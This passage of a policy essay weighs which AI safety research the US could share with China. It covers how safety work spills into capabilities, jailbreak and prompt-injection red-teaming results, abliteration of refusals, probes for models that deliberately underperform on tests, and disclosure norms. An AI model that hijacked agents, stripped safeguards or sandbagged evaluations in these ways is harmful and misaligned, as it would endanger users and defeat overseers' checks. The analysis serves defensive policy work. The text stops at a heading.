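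Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked 13 experts to score the feasibility and value of official talks on 12 subjects. Seven were former American officials who had dealt with China, and six worked on AI safety or took part in Track II dialogues. The former officials gave only two subjects a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The subjects that scored highest on feasibility and value combined were chemical, biological, nuclear and similar threats; biosecurity controls on models; risks from non-state actors; and nuclear risk.

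Bucknall and colleagues list chemical and biological weapons among the subjects with the most danger of leaking secrets. The conflict with Kimmel's experts is smaller than it looks, because they were judging what governments could usefully talk about, and officials can compare worries about terrorists without exchanging test questions. The conflict would become real if the talks went well. Kimmel wants a working group to begin with simple exchanges of information and build up to "genuine technical and political cooperation", and somebody would then have to decide whether to share the test questions. Kimmel's panel was also small, with thirteen people drawn from one diplomat's contacts and referrals, and none of the former officials was Chinese.

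A Chinese list of topics points to a similar conclusion. *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*, a translated Tsinghua article by Wang, was written after Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI. It argues that subjects outside traditional defence, including the use of AI against crime and terrorism, are more promising than military ones.

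The lists also share contributors and sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent. Siddiqui was a lead author of both the Bucknall paper and the study of documents, and he advised Guest and Williams. Kimmel took some of his subjects from a Siddiqui report. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*, to which Bucknall contributed, cites his paper to support cooperation on "risk evaluations", among other things, although the paper ranks evaluations among the harder areas.

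### The areas nobody has rated properly

The four areas leave out alignment training and interpretability, two of the subjects people most often have in mind when they talk about safety research. Later lists do not fill this gap well. Siddiqui and colleagues show that both countries care about interpretability and that the American documents express more hope that it will help, but not what a rival would gain from a particular finding. The Singapore paper sets priorities for research on aligning and controlling models but does not rate how risky it would be to share the results.

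Like the London signatories, the Singapore contributors want shared filters that keep weapons-related material out of training data. Such a filter should score well on the first two risks, because it reduces what a model learns. It might do badly on the third, because software that can pick out the few hundred dangerous papers among millions could also help a weapons programme find them.

Guest and Williams give the most direct judgement on the two missing areas, and it weighs against sharing. They count better techniques for training on human feedback among the methods that make a system both safer and more capable. They also report that interpretability work done for safety seems to have helped developers build models that can handle longer texts. Either area could still belong with verification if the capability gains are usually small compared with the safety gains, but a table of "minimal"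 and "moderate" ratings cannot show whether they are.

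## How much safety research improves AI capabilities

Supporters of sharing assume that safety research adds little to a rival's AI capabilities, while RAND assumes it can add a good deal. Neither has quantified the effect. A government deciding what to share would find it useful to know how much a method would add to the rival's existing capabilities.

Suppose an American laboratory publishes a paper on training models to stop and check their work when they are unsure. Its models make fewer false claims and, as a side effect, solve 66% of a set of programming problems instead of 60%. A Chinese laboratory with a cruder version of the method already gets similar models to 64%, so the paper would raise its score by two percentage points. If it would have closed that gap by itself in four months, it gains the two points four months earlier. A laboratory that had nothing similar, and would not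 have found the method for three years, would gain all six points three years earlier.

Most of the evidence concerns how much a method speeds up AI everywhere, which can overstate or understate how much it helps a particular rival. A generally useful method may give that rival nothing new, while one that saves computing power may help a country short of chips more than anyone else.

### Learning from human feedback

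The best-documented case of safety research improving capabilities is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Engineers use people's ratings to train a model that predicts which answers people will prefer, then train another model to produce answers that the first one rates highly.

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017, describes its history in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He wanted to find ways to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot easily judge. These methods all need expensive human judgments, which most researchers he spoke to thought impractical, so he first tried to show that the simplest version worked. His manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real people's ratings instead of simulated ones. A 2017 trial on a language model was too disappointing to pursue. By 2019, a larger OpenAI team started by Geoffrey Irving had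 the method working on language models, and later teams prepared it for products. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

A 2017 test of whether RLHF improved capabilities would probably have found little effect, because the language models of the time were too weak to benefit much from it. Christiano also underestimated, by a factor of roughly a hundred, how large models had to be for some related methods to start working. A safety method can therefore start improving capabilities years after its publication, once models have grown.

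Christiano thinks RLHF mattered less to ChatGPT than people assume. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he argues that OpenAI had greatly improved the underlying model since GPT-3 and had made it easy for the public to use. He thinks training on well-written example conversations would have worked about as well as RLHF. He mentions comparisons of two OpenAI models, one trained on examples and one with RLHF, that found a real but modest difference.

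His main critic in the thread cites Sydney in reply, the chatbot that Microsoft put into its Bing search engine in early 2023. The critic considered Sydney commercially unviable because it behaved so badly. Microsoft seems to have trained it without RLHF, though that is an outsider's guess. If the guess is right, ordinary test scores miss much of RLHF's benefit, because two models can answer exam questions equally well while only one stays polite when thousands of people try to provoke it.

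Christiano guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days, and that the release of ChatGPT had brought it forward by one to four weeks. The critic guessed eight to sixteen weeks for ChatGPT, because it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and drawn about $10 billion into AI. Both estimates are guesses, and Christiano was defending his own work. But even the critic's upper figure is under four months, and it covers the whole effect of ChatGPT, not only that of RLHF.

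The estimates don't show who gained. OpenAI had been publishing papers on the method since 2017, yet the critic says that by the time of ChatGPT, Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused laboratory that had built its own version, and it had many of the same people. This is slightly too strong, since DeepMind trained a chatbot called Sparrow on human feedback in 2022, but Irving had moved there from OpenAI. Until ChatGPT's success, the method seems to have spread more through researchers changing jobs than through papers. If that is typical, letting researchers publish gives rival laboratories less capability than letting them move to those laboratories.

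### Interpretability and more efficient designs

RAND's remark that interpretability has inspired more efficient designs probably refers to work on induction heads. Most chatbots use a design called the transformer, in which a mechanism called attention compares each word with the words before it. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons, so long texts take a lot of computing. Interpretability researchers at Anthropic identified induction heads, parts of the model that find an earlier appearance of the current word and copy what came after it. If a letter mentions "Mrs Okafor" in its first line and the model has just written "Mrs" again, an induction head makes "Okafor" the likely next word. Designers of more efficient models can therefore try to build a component that does the same lookup with less computing.

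Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), report that two capabilities papers cited the induction-heads work as a core motivation, and that the researchers who wrote them confirmed this. They knew of no other case in which research on the workings of particular models had clearly led to capability gains, and of no attempt to make a model easier to interpret that had also made it more capable.

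H3 ("Hungry Hungry Hippos") was one of the designs that started the argument. In the comments on *Interpretability externalities case study*, Chan recalls that people in AI safety worried about H3 as a capability advance that had come out of interpretability. He doesn't think it should change anyone's mind much, beyond showing that such papers exist. Another argument in the thread is that almost every attempt to build clever structure into a model eventually loses to using more computing power, with attention among the few exceptions.

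That argument is less reassuring when the reader is a Chinese company, because export controls make it harder for the company to use more computing power.

The size of the spillover also depends on what counts as interpretability. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford website, credits long study of attention with "numerous fundamental improvements", including some from work on "attention sinks", words that receive heavy attention even though they carry little meaning. But the essay concedes that much of this work was informal analysis, unlike the structured methods now associated with the field. Under a broad definition that includes such analysis, interpretability has often improved capabilities. If the term covers only safety researchers' attempts to map a model's internal mechanisms, there are few known cases, and nobody has shown how much of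 the improvement in those cases came from the interpretability finding.

### What the correlations show

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to use data to separate safety from capability. The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, such as school mathematics and medical questions. A model that does well on one of these tests usually does well on the others, so they used a standard technique, principal component analysis, to find the single combined score that best captured the differences between models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the test scores.

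They then ranked the models by this capability score and by each safety test, and measured how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and a negative number means that more capable models tended to do worse on safety. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues treated correlations under 0.40 as low.

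| What the test measures | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing everyday ethical norms | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Avoiding stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 |
| Expressing the right degree of confidence | RMS calibration error | 0.20 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
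| Not flattering the user | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

Around half of the safety tests tracked capability. The table shows that more capable models score higher on TruthfulQA, but it doesn't measure spillover, because it can't show whether research on truthfulness makes models more capable. A company can raise its score on the tests in the top three rows by training a bigger model, and then describe the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues also found that plausible arguments were a poor guide to which tests would track capability, which is a problem for any official who has to judge a paper by its stated purpose.

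They also found that some of the best models without chat training scored higher on MT-Bench than many models with it. This finding bears more directly on RLHF and supports Christiano's view that the underlying model matters more than the final tuning.

Results from later studies have been more mixed. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for analysis. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other tests of the same safety property. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strongly negative. A shared marking method predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did. For instance, two tests that used an AI model to grade free-form answers tended to rank models alike, whatever they were meant to measure.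 The main findings held for models from before and after October 2024.

Small samples can also produce misleading correlations. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety tests for AI agents on up to 22 models. In one test, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Across the first nine models, the share of harmless records that a model correctly cleared had a correlation of 0.85 with general knowledge. Across 20 models, the correlation was 0.16. The test's headline score, calculated from the same answers, still had a correlation of 0.76, so whether safety appears to track capability depends on which score a researcher reports. The headline score is also easy to game, since a program that called every record unsafe would have beaten five of the 21 models with valid results.

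Other tests of agents also give conflicting results. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests computer-use agents on long tasks, found that more capable models behaved more safely. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to use dangerous abilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general quality.

All these studies compare different companies' models, which differ in size, data and training. To measure spillover directly, researchers would train two copies of one model that differ only in the safety method, then give both the same capability tests. To find out what a rival would gain, they would train one copy with the rival's current method. The comparison of OpenAI's two models that Christiano mentions comes closest to this design and showed a modest effect.

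### Tests that become training targets

RAND worries that a rival could use a test of hacking ability to train a model to hack, but does not claim this has happened. In a milder, documented case, a test with a safety purpose became an ordinary measure of progress. GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, was intended to help researchers study how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Ren and colleagues found that it tracked capability closely, with a correlation of 0.78. Two years later, Wang and colleagues were using it to measure general knowledge.

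A benchmark can direct a company's effort without teaching its models much. The version of GPQA that Wang and colleagues used has 198 questions, and a model that memorised the answers would be no better at chemistry. Practice environments, such as simulated networks for a model to break into, pose a greater danger. An exemption could reasonably treat question lists and practice environments differently, even though researchers call both evaluations.

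Hobbhahn and Chan have almost the opposite worry about published tests. If companies train their models to pass a public test for deception, the models may learn to avoid only the kinds of deception it covers. The test would then stop working as a warning, even though nobody's capabilities had improved. Hobbhahn and Chan therefore recommend keeping some safety tests in reserve, a restriction that would apply to domestic companies as much as to Chinese ones.

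### The argument over publishing interpretability

Hobbhahn and Chan asked several researchers whether work on models' inner mechanisms should be public, and the answers ranged from almost always to hardly ever.

One argument for publishing interpretability research is that a new paper speeds up interpretability much more than capabilities, because very few people work on interpretability and a great many work on capabilities, as one commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* points out. Publication also brings in academics who would otherwise work on capabilities, and it exposes mistakes. Another argument in the thread is that interpretability tools would improve as cars and guns did, through thousands of small changes by the people who used them. Its author would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if everyone who built a model could look inside it.

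Stephen Casper adds that techniques for making models easier to interpret often make them worse at their tasks. Neel Nanda worries about findings that would directly help capabilities researchers, but thinks that trying to trace every indirect effect would paralyse the field. He also thinks that when research is too harmful to publish, researchers usually should not have started it.

A contributor identified only as Lucius makes the best argument on the other side. He thinks aligning a model properly may require understanding models well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand, without training. Anyone who understood models that well could also build much better ones. On this view, interpretability has done little for capabilities because it does not yet work very well, and its benefits for safety and capabilities will grow together. A commenter in the thread compares interpretability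 to quantum mechanics, which has no separate branches for reactors and bombs.

If Lucius is right, the record so far is poor evidence of how much future safety research will improve capabilities. Hobbhahn and Chan agree with him about this, and add that a few findings have most of the impact. Several harmless papers are therefore weak evidence that the next one will be harmless. This is a problem for a blanket exemption, which would cover the rare foundational discovery along with the hundreds of papers that don't help a rival.

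Hobbhahn and Chan would therefore publish according to risk. They would first share a basic discovery about how neural networks store information with a few trusted people. They see less risk in methods for detecting a particular concept inside a model, and very little in a paper that finds one more example of a known mechanism. Nate Soares would go further and create a large interpretability community whose members share findings freely with each other but not with outsiders, and promise not to use them to advance capabilities.

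The participants were mostly worried about any developer who would speed up AI, and did not single out China. To Washington, a Chinese laboratory is another reader that might speed up AI. Soares's proposal for a closed circle would be the hardest to reconcile with a dispute between states, because including Chinese researchers would mean relying on promises that neither government could check, and excluding them would amount to a restriction.

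### How soon a rival would find the method itself

RAND's point about a lead of months is an assumption, and the dispute over RLHF shows how hard it would be to test. Christiano believes that John Schulman's team at OpenAI, which he thinks built ChatGPT, would have developed RLHF or something equally good without him. The critic replies that Schulman also cared about safety and might have held back if someone had convinced him that RLHF would speed up AI. The people and dates are known, but the two still disagree about whether the method would have appeared as early without Christiano.

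Hobbhahn and Chan observe that most capability advances have come from broad ideas and trial and error, without detailed knowledge of how models work. A well-funded rival can do its own trial and error, so withholding an interpretability paper may delay the rival only a little. But each trial uses computing power, so a company short of chips will take longer to find the same improvement.

AI systems that could do research themselves would shorten the time other laboratories need to rediscover a method. A laboratory with a strong enough model might need to know only that a method exists to have the model search for it, in which case keeping the details secret would protect much less. But the company that found the method first would also be using AI to develop the next one, so its lead would not necessarily shrink.

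### Spillover by kind of research

Alignment training has the largest known spillover into AI capabilities, as RLHF shows. RLHF is already public, so the remaining risk lies in new training methods, especially those for scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on work that people can't check. Ren and colleagues found that the tests used in scalable oversight research measured almost nothing but capabilities. A method that let people reliably correct a model's advanced mathematics would probably also make the model better at mathematics.

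Teaching models to refuse dangerous requests seems to have little effect on their capabilities, and the effect is often negative. Desai and colleagues found that models which refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 had the same side effect. However, the Sydney episode suggests that a company may be unable to sell a chatbot until it behaves acceptably. A Chinese company that already sells successful chatbots has already made that gain. Removing weapons knowledge from a model should also add little to its capabilities.

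Written evaluation questions and scoring rules would do little to help a rival improve its AI. Practice environments used for evaluations could help a good deal, though there is no documented case of a rival training on one. Verification research is not known to improve capabilities, which is consistent with the low rating from Bucknall and colleagues.

Interpretability research has done little to improve AI capabilities so far, apart from a few designs that used less computing, and its future effect is unknown. Tools that detect a particular behaviour in a finished model look safe to share. A general account of how models store and combine information could be the most valuable safety result, but nobody can say in advance how much it would also help someone build a better model with fewer chips.

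## What jailbreak, robustness and interpretability findings reveal to a rival

A safety finding can help a rival even if it doesn't improve the rival's own AI. Suppose a paper shows that a company's email-sorting assistant will obey instructions hidden in a stranger's message. A reader could use that finding to take over the assistant, and perhaps other assistants built on the same model.

This is counter-AI knowledge, which helps someone defeat, mislead or disable another party's AI system. CSIAC (2022), a US Defense Department information centre, described counter-AI methods in a briefing as ways to "degrade, deny, deceive, and/or manipulate AI systems".

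Two kinds of attack matter most for chatbots and agents. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get a model to do something its developer has forbidden. In a hijacking, an outsider plants instructions where somebody else's AI agent will read them. A rival state might jailbreak an American model to get help with a cyberattack, or hijack an American company's agent to steal the company's files.

Armies are exposed too if they build on commercial models. Suppose an army adapts a commercial model to plan fuel deliveries, and a public paper shows that the model accepts forged invoices. The adapted model probably has the same weakness, so an enemy that reads the paper knows what to try first, though it would still have to get a forged invoice into the army's system. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has said that attacks on AI had not been "practically demonstrated in operational settings", according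 to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military researchers eye project to assess vulnerabilities of artificial intelligence (AI)*. The danger to military systems is therefore mostly inferred from what happens to commercial ones.

### A flaw in one product

The jailbreak Amazon reported in June 2026 was a flaw in one product. A company that runs a model on its own computers can fix such a flaw for every user at once, as Anthropic did with its new classifier. A paper published after the fix gives attackers little help and shows other developers what to check.

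But flaws in AI models are harder to fix completely than flaws in ordinary software. A programmer can remove a software flaw by adding a missing check, while training a classifier to block a jailbreak technique makes it fail more often, but a variation may still work. When it restored Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that software flaws are generally easier to find and fix than jailbreaks, and that it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust. CAISI also warned that systems protected against known hijacking attacks can still be vulnerable to new ones.

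The time an expert needs to break a safeguard is one measure of its strength. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compares two leading systems, tested six months apart, by how long testers took to find a universal jailbreak covering requests about biological weapons and other misuse of biology. Breaking the earlier system took ten minutes, because the testers could apply a flaw that was already public. Breaking the later one took more than seven hours and a new technique. The institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

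The ten-minute result shows the harm publication can do when a developer leaves a known flaw unfixed. Secrecy would have slowed the testers, but so would fixing the flaw. Protection also varies by subject, and *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) put the effort at five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that by January 2026 testers had spent over 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts on an Anthropic defence without finding a universal jailbreak, though they found narrower ones. In April the British institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The testers and models were different, so these results don't show that safeguards got worse.

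Publishing a flaw in one product helps attackers more than defenders until the flaw is repaired. Delaying publication until then solves most of the problem, and researchers would have little reason afterwards to keep the finding from a particular country.

### A weakness that many models share

No single company can repair a weakness that many models share. The best evidence on such weaknesses comes from a public competition that Gray Swan, an AI security company, held with the British institute, CAISI and several developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models in 41 invented scenarios. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent did the harmful thing and gave its user no sign of it. Participants succeeded 8,648 times and beat every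 model at least once, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5, the hardest model to hijack, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the others. Attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, one of the easiest, succeeded 0% of the time on Opus 4.5 and 25% to 64% of the time on weaker models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* emphasizes the same pattern, but it isn't an independent check because CAISI helped with the analysis.

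These figures probably overstate the practical danger. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew which harmful action to aim for, which real attackers usually wouldn't. They could also adapt a trick from one model to another, which makes weaknesses look more widely shared than they are. Gemini 3 Pro is a better test because it was not in the competition. The old attacks worked on it 16% of the time, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A new model can evidently be much less vulnerable than its predecessor to the same attacks, though not immune.

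One family of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues suspect the cause is something the models share, such as how developers train them to follow instructions. If they are right, blocking one phrase or trick will not help much.

The pattern makes an even exchange of attack data with China hard to arrange. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were among the hardest to hijack, so a Beijing laboratory that received the attacks on them would learn how to attack nearly everyone's models, while an American laboratory that received the attacks on Qwen would learn little it could use against a robust model. The Beijing laboratory would also gain more for defence, because developers can train a model on successful attacks to resist them.

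This gap may be narrowing. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks worked on the Chinese model, which was released that June. The model also withstood attacks that CAISI developed automatically for longer than other open-weight models did, though not as long as closed American ones.

Gray Swan's researchers decided what to release based on who could use it. They published their testing software and 95 attacks on Qwen that had not worked on any closed model. Participating developers received the attacks on their own models and on open-weight ones, and only the British and American institutes received everything. The paper describes the most widely effective attacks in general terms. This seems sensible for a shared weakness, although the only company whose weaknesses became public was Alibaba, which is Chinese. None of the paper's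 co-authors worked there, and it is unclear whether the company received any warning.

The competition is now held repeatedly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists rounds in late 2025 and early 2026, then in April, June, July and August.

### Defences, and explanations of why they fail

Developers can use a paper on a defence to protect their users, and attackers can use it to look for ways round the defence. Defenders usually gain more, because a defence that works only while nobody understands it is a poor one. Dziemian and colleagues cite research that easily beat defences whose inventors had reported no successful attacks. Their own competition included SecAlign, a model that Meta trained to resist hijacking. It was one of the open-weight models, which they describe as generally less robust. Outside testing can expose such problems before people rely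 on a defence.

A government that hopes to attack a rival's AI has a reason to withhold a good defence. If the Chinese army's agents became as hard to hijack as Opus 4.5, American cyber units would have fewer opportunities to attack them. But the same defence would also protect Chinese hospitals, and American companies that use Chinese models, from criminals.

Interpretability findings can help attackers or defenders. UK AISI has tested probes, which check a model's internals for signs that it is deliberately doing badly on a test. On small models, the probes worked well on both easy and hard tasks, while monitors that read only the model's output got worse as tasks got harder. Both methods did worse on a larger model with a more complex task. Publishing these results mostly helps defenders, because probes are much harder to evade without access to the model's internals.

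Research on how models represent refusal has been more useful to attackers. It led to abliteration, a low-compute way to remove refusals from open-weight models, which CAISI lists among those models' weaknesses. This is probably the clearest case of an interpretability finding becoming counter-AI knowledge, though it did not help attackers against closed models.

A general account of why defences fail helps attackers least, because it doesn't include instructions for attacking a particular system. UK AISI found that general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack, and concluded that resistance depends mostly on how much effort developers put into it. A developer learns that its next model won't resist attacks better just because it is more capable.

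According to an article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, the weakness is "impossible to address completely" because operators can't be sure what a system has learned. Patches can't remove that uncertainty, but engineers can reduce the damage a hijacked agent causes by limiting what it is allowed to do.

A new method for finding jailbreaks is much more useful to attackers, even if its inventors also explain why defences fail. In February 2026 the British institute published an automated method that works on closed models. CNAS credits the method with "a new era of easier jailbreak discovery", but does not say whether testers used it on GPT-5.5. Publication gave attackers a tool and let every developer test against it. Whether this did more good than harm depends on whether hostile states already had something similar, which outsiders can't know.

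### Why open-weight models are different

The developer of an open-weight model can release a better version, but it can't repair the copies people have already downloaded or stop people from removing their safeguards. Davies reported that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

Keeping jailbreaks secret protects little when the model is open. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks that involved writing code to exploit software flaws, so an attacker would not have needed a jailbreak for them. Secrecy about hijacking matters more, because the victim is an honest user whose copy of the model will not be repaired automatically.

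Open models also limit how long it is useful to keep a closed model's jailbreak secret. UK AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between defenders learning of a dangerous ability and attackers being able to use it. CAISI judged the cyber abilities of GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. Hiding a jailbreak that unlocked Opus 4.6's hacking skills was therefore useful for about four months, after which an attacker could download a model with similar skills. The strongest closed models still have a longer lead. On an exploit-writing test, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%.

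American researchers can study China's open models without permission, while Chinese researchers can test closed American models only as customers, if at all. In September 2025 CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and announced the results in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Under a common jailbreak, the most secure of the three answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow a hijacker's instructions. Both attackers and DeepSeek could learn from the announcement that the models were weak, but it did not give attackers a new technique.

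### What software security does

By established practice, security researchers who find a software flaw tell the maker privately, give it time to prepare a fix, and then publish. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. The reasoning is that defenders gain more from knowing what to fix than attackers gain from the same report. Anthropic quotes the American government's view that telling the maker about a new flaw is nearly always "clearly in the national interest". The government still keeps some flaws secret for its own spying. American export rules make some allowance for reporting flaws across borders.

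Warning the maker before publication suits a flaw in one closed product, because only one company needs to be told. A shared weakness may affect models from a dozen makers, some of them in a rival country. If a researcher warned Google and Anthropic but not Alibaba, Alibaba's users would be exposed on the day of publication. Warning Alibaba early might also alert the Chinese government. Since 2021 China has required makers of network products to report flaws to its industry ministry within two days, though it is unclear whether the rule covers jailbreaks.

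CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to run a standing process for receiving jailbreak reports, reproducing each attack, trying it on other companies' models, rating it and authorising public disclosure. This would quickly reveal weaknesses that models share. But the National Security Agency also breaks into foreign computers, so it would have a motive to keep quiet about weaknesses in Chinese models, and foreign researchers might not trust the agency with their reports.

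### A scale for rating jailbreaks

The June dispute was partly about how serious one jailbreak was, and the industry had no agreed way to measure that. In July Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, on which it had worked with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers score four things:

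- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or attack tasks on which the same technique works.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

Reviewers add up the scores to get a level. They may raise it, for instance if the developer can't fix the jailbreak quickly, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

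Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell would have been serious when no other tool could find it. Today the same jailbreak would rate CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw.

The Amazon jailbreak would probably score very low on this scale. The scale therefore builds in Anthropic's position in the June argument, which officials who want to control any dangerous ability would not accept.

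Discoverability also makes the scale a poor guide to what researchers should publish. A jailbreak scores zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and gets the full score if it is public. Publishing can therefore only raise the rating, and the scale doesn't measure what defenders learn. That is reasonable for a company deciding how fast to respond, but a government that used the scale to decide which findings to share would ignore the benefits of sharing them.

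CNAS proposes similar criteria but separates publishing a technique from publishing the exact words that carry it out, a useful distinction for anyone editing a paper. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares Anthropic's scale with the scoring systems that security teams have used for two decades to rate software flaws.

Anthropic also opened a programme for reporting Fable 5 jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform that companies use to collect and often reward security reports. It is setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock, and has promised to start countermeasures immediately against the most severe class of jailbreak. It has also promised to notify the American government of serious jailbreaks, so a researcher in Shanghai who reports one should expect American officials to hear of it, much as an American who warns Alibaba might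 expect Chinese officials to hear of the warning.

### Secrecy and untested systems

A former CIA official who led the agency's digital transformation wrote in The Cipher Brief that the race to protect AI from manipulation may be the most consequential AI competition of all. An article on the website of CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, predicted that the United States and its adversaries would protect their own AI while looking for ways to attack each other's. On this view, publishing a weakness in a widely used model helps armies on both sides repair their own systems and attack their rivals'.

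Executive Order 13526, which set American classification rules in 2009, lets officials classify vulnerabilities in systems that relate to national security. The order applies to information the government owns, controls or commissions. Officials could use it to classify a test of an army's targeting software, but not a university's independent paper on a commercial chatbot.

The main objection to secrecy is that it can leave a country's own systems untested. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How vulnerable is battlefield artificial intelligence (AI) to cyber and electronic warfare*, DARPA officials warned that there was no way to assess the military's deployed AI for vulnerability to attack. DARPA's SABER project is meant to build a specialist team to do this. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) recommended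 that the US Air Force attack the AI component itself during testing, and acknowledged that the tests could not cover everything.

The objection is weaker than it sounds, because a team with security clearances can attack its own side's systems and keep the results secret. But the right people are hard to find. In Gray Swan's competition, four of the five most widely effective families of attack each came from a single participant. A defence ministry that relied on its own staff would need to have already hired those four people. An open competition on commercial models can find them, and the ministry can then try their methods on its own systems in private. Neither step requires publishing an attack that still works.

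## Whether a safer rival makes everyone safer

Sharing a safety method with a rival could be pointless or harmful even if the method would barely make the rival's AI more capable and would not show anyone how to attack the sharing government's systems. The rival might be unable to use the method without close help from the engineers who invented it, or it might become confident enough to use AI for jobs it had considered too dangerous.

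The best historical evidence on both problems comes from nuclear weapons. American officials have had to decide several times whether to help another country keep its weapons safe.

### What the United States shared, and when

Short accounts usually say that the United States gave the Soviet Union permissive action links (PALs) for its nuclear weapons and refused them to China and Pakistan. Jeffrey Ding (2024), in *Keep your enemies safer*, tells a more complicated story, based on archives and interviews. Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compares four cases:

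| Country | Years | Technology | American decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–1963 | Basic | Shared |
| China | 1990–1999 | Complex | Withheld |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | Shared |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex | Withheld |

The United States gave the Soviet Union information about PALs during the years of the Berlin Wall and the Cuban missile crisis, when the two countries hardly trusted each other. But the help was modest, because Soviet engineers learned about a kind of lock and still had to build their own. The help Washington later withheld from China and Pakistan was more complicated, so the cases differ in more than American officials' attitudes toward each country.

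The usual account also leaves out Russia, which received complex technology after the Soviet Union collapsed. This omission affects the lesson people draw for AI. RAND credits the success with PALs to a history of contact between American and Soviet experts, and recommends talking to Chinese AI experts now so that cooperation is possible later. According to Ding, such contact was crucial for the Russian programme but not for the exchange of 1961–1963. RAND's advice may still be sound, but the Russian programme supports it better than the earlier exchange does.

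RAND also says that a lack of earlier engagement impeded cooperation with China, but that is true only in a narrow sense. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, recalls that the two countries began to cooperate on science after the political opening of the early 1970s, and soon afterwards on nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) describes China as a latecomer that was "eager to learn". The countries did not have a similar record of work on the weapons themselves.

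American and Chinese weapons scientists started an exchange in 1994. It ended in 1999, the year a congressional committee under Representative Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs. Some contact later resumed on less sensitive subjects. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford centre's work with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020 on problems such as terrorists obtaining nuclear or radioactive material. The two governments opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016, but strategic competition has since "derailed official engagement", according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks. NTI co-hosted an unofficial meeting of experts at the Beijing centre in July 2026.

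### Why complexity matters

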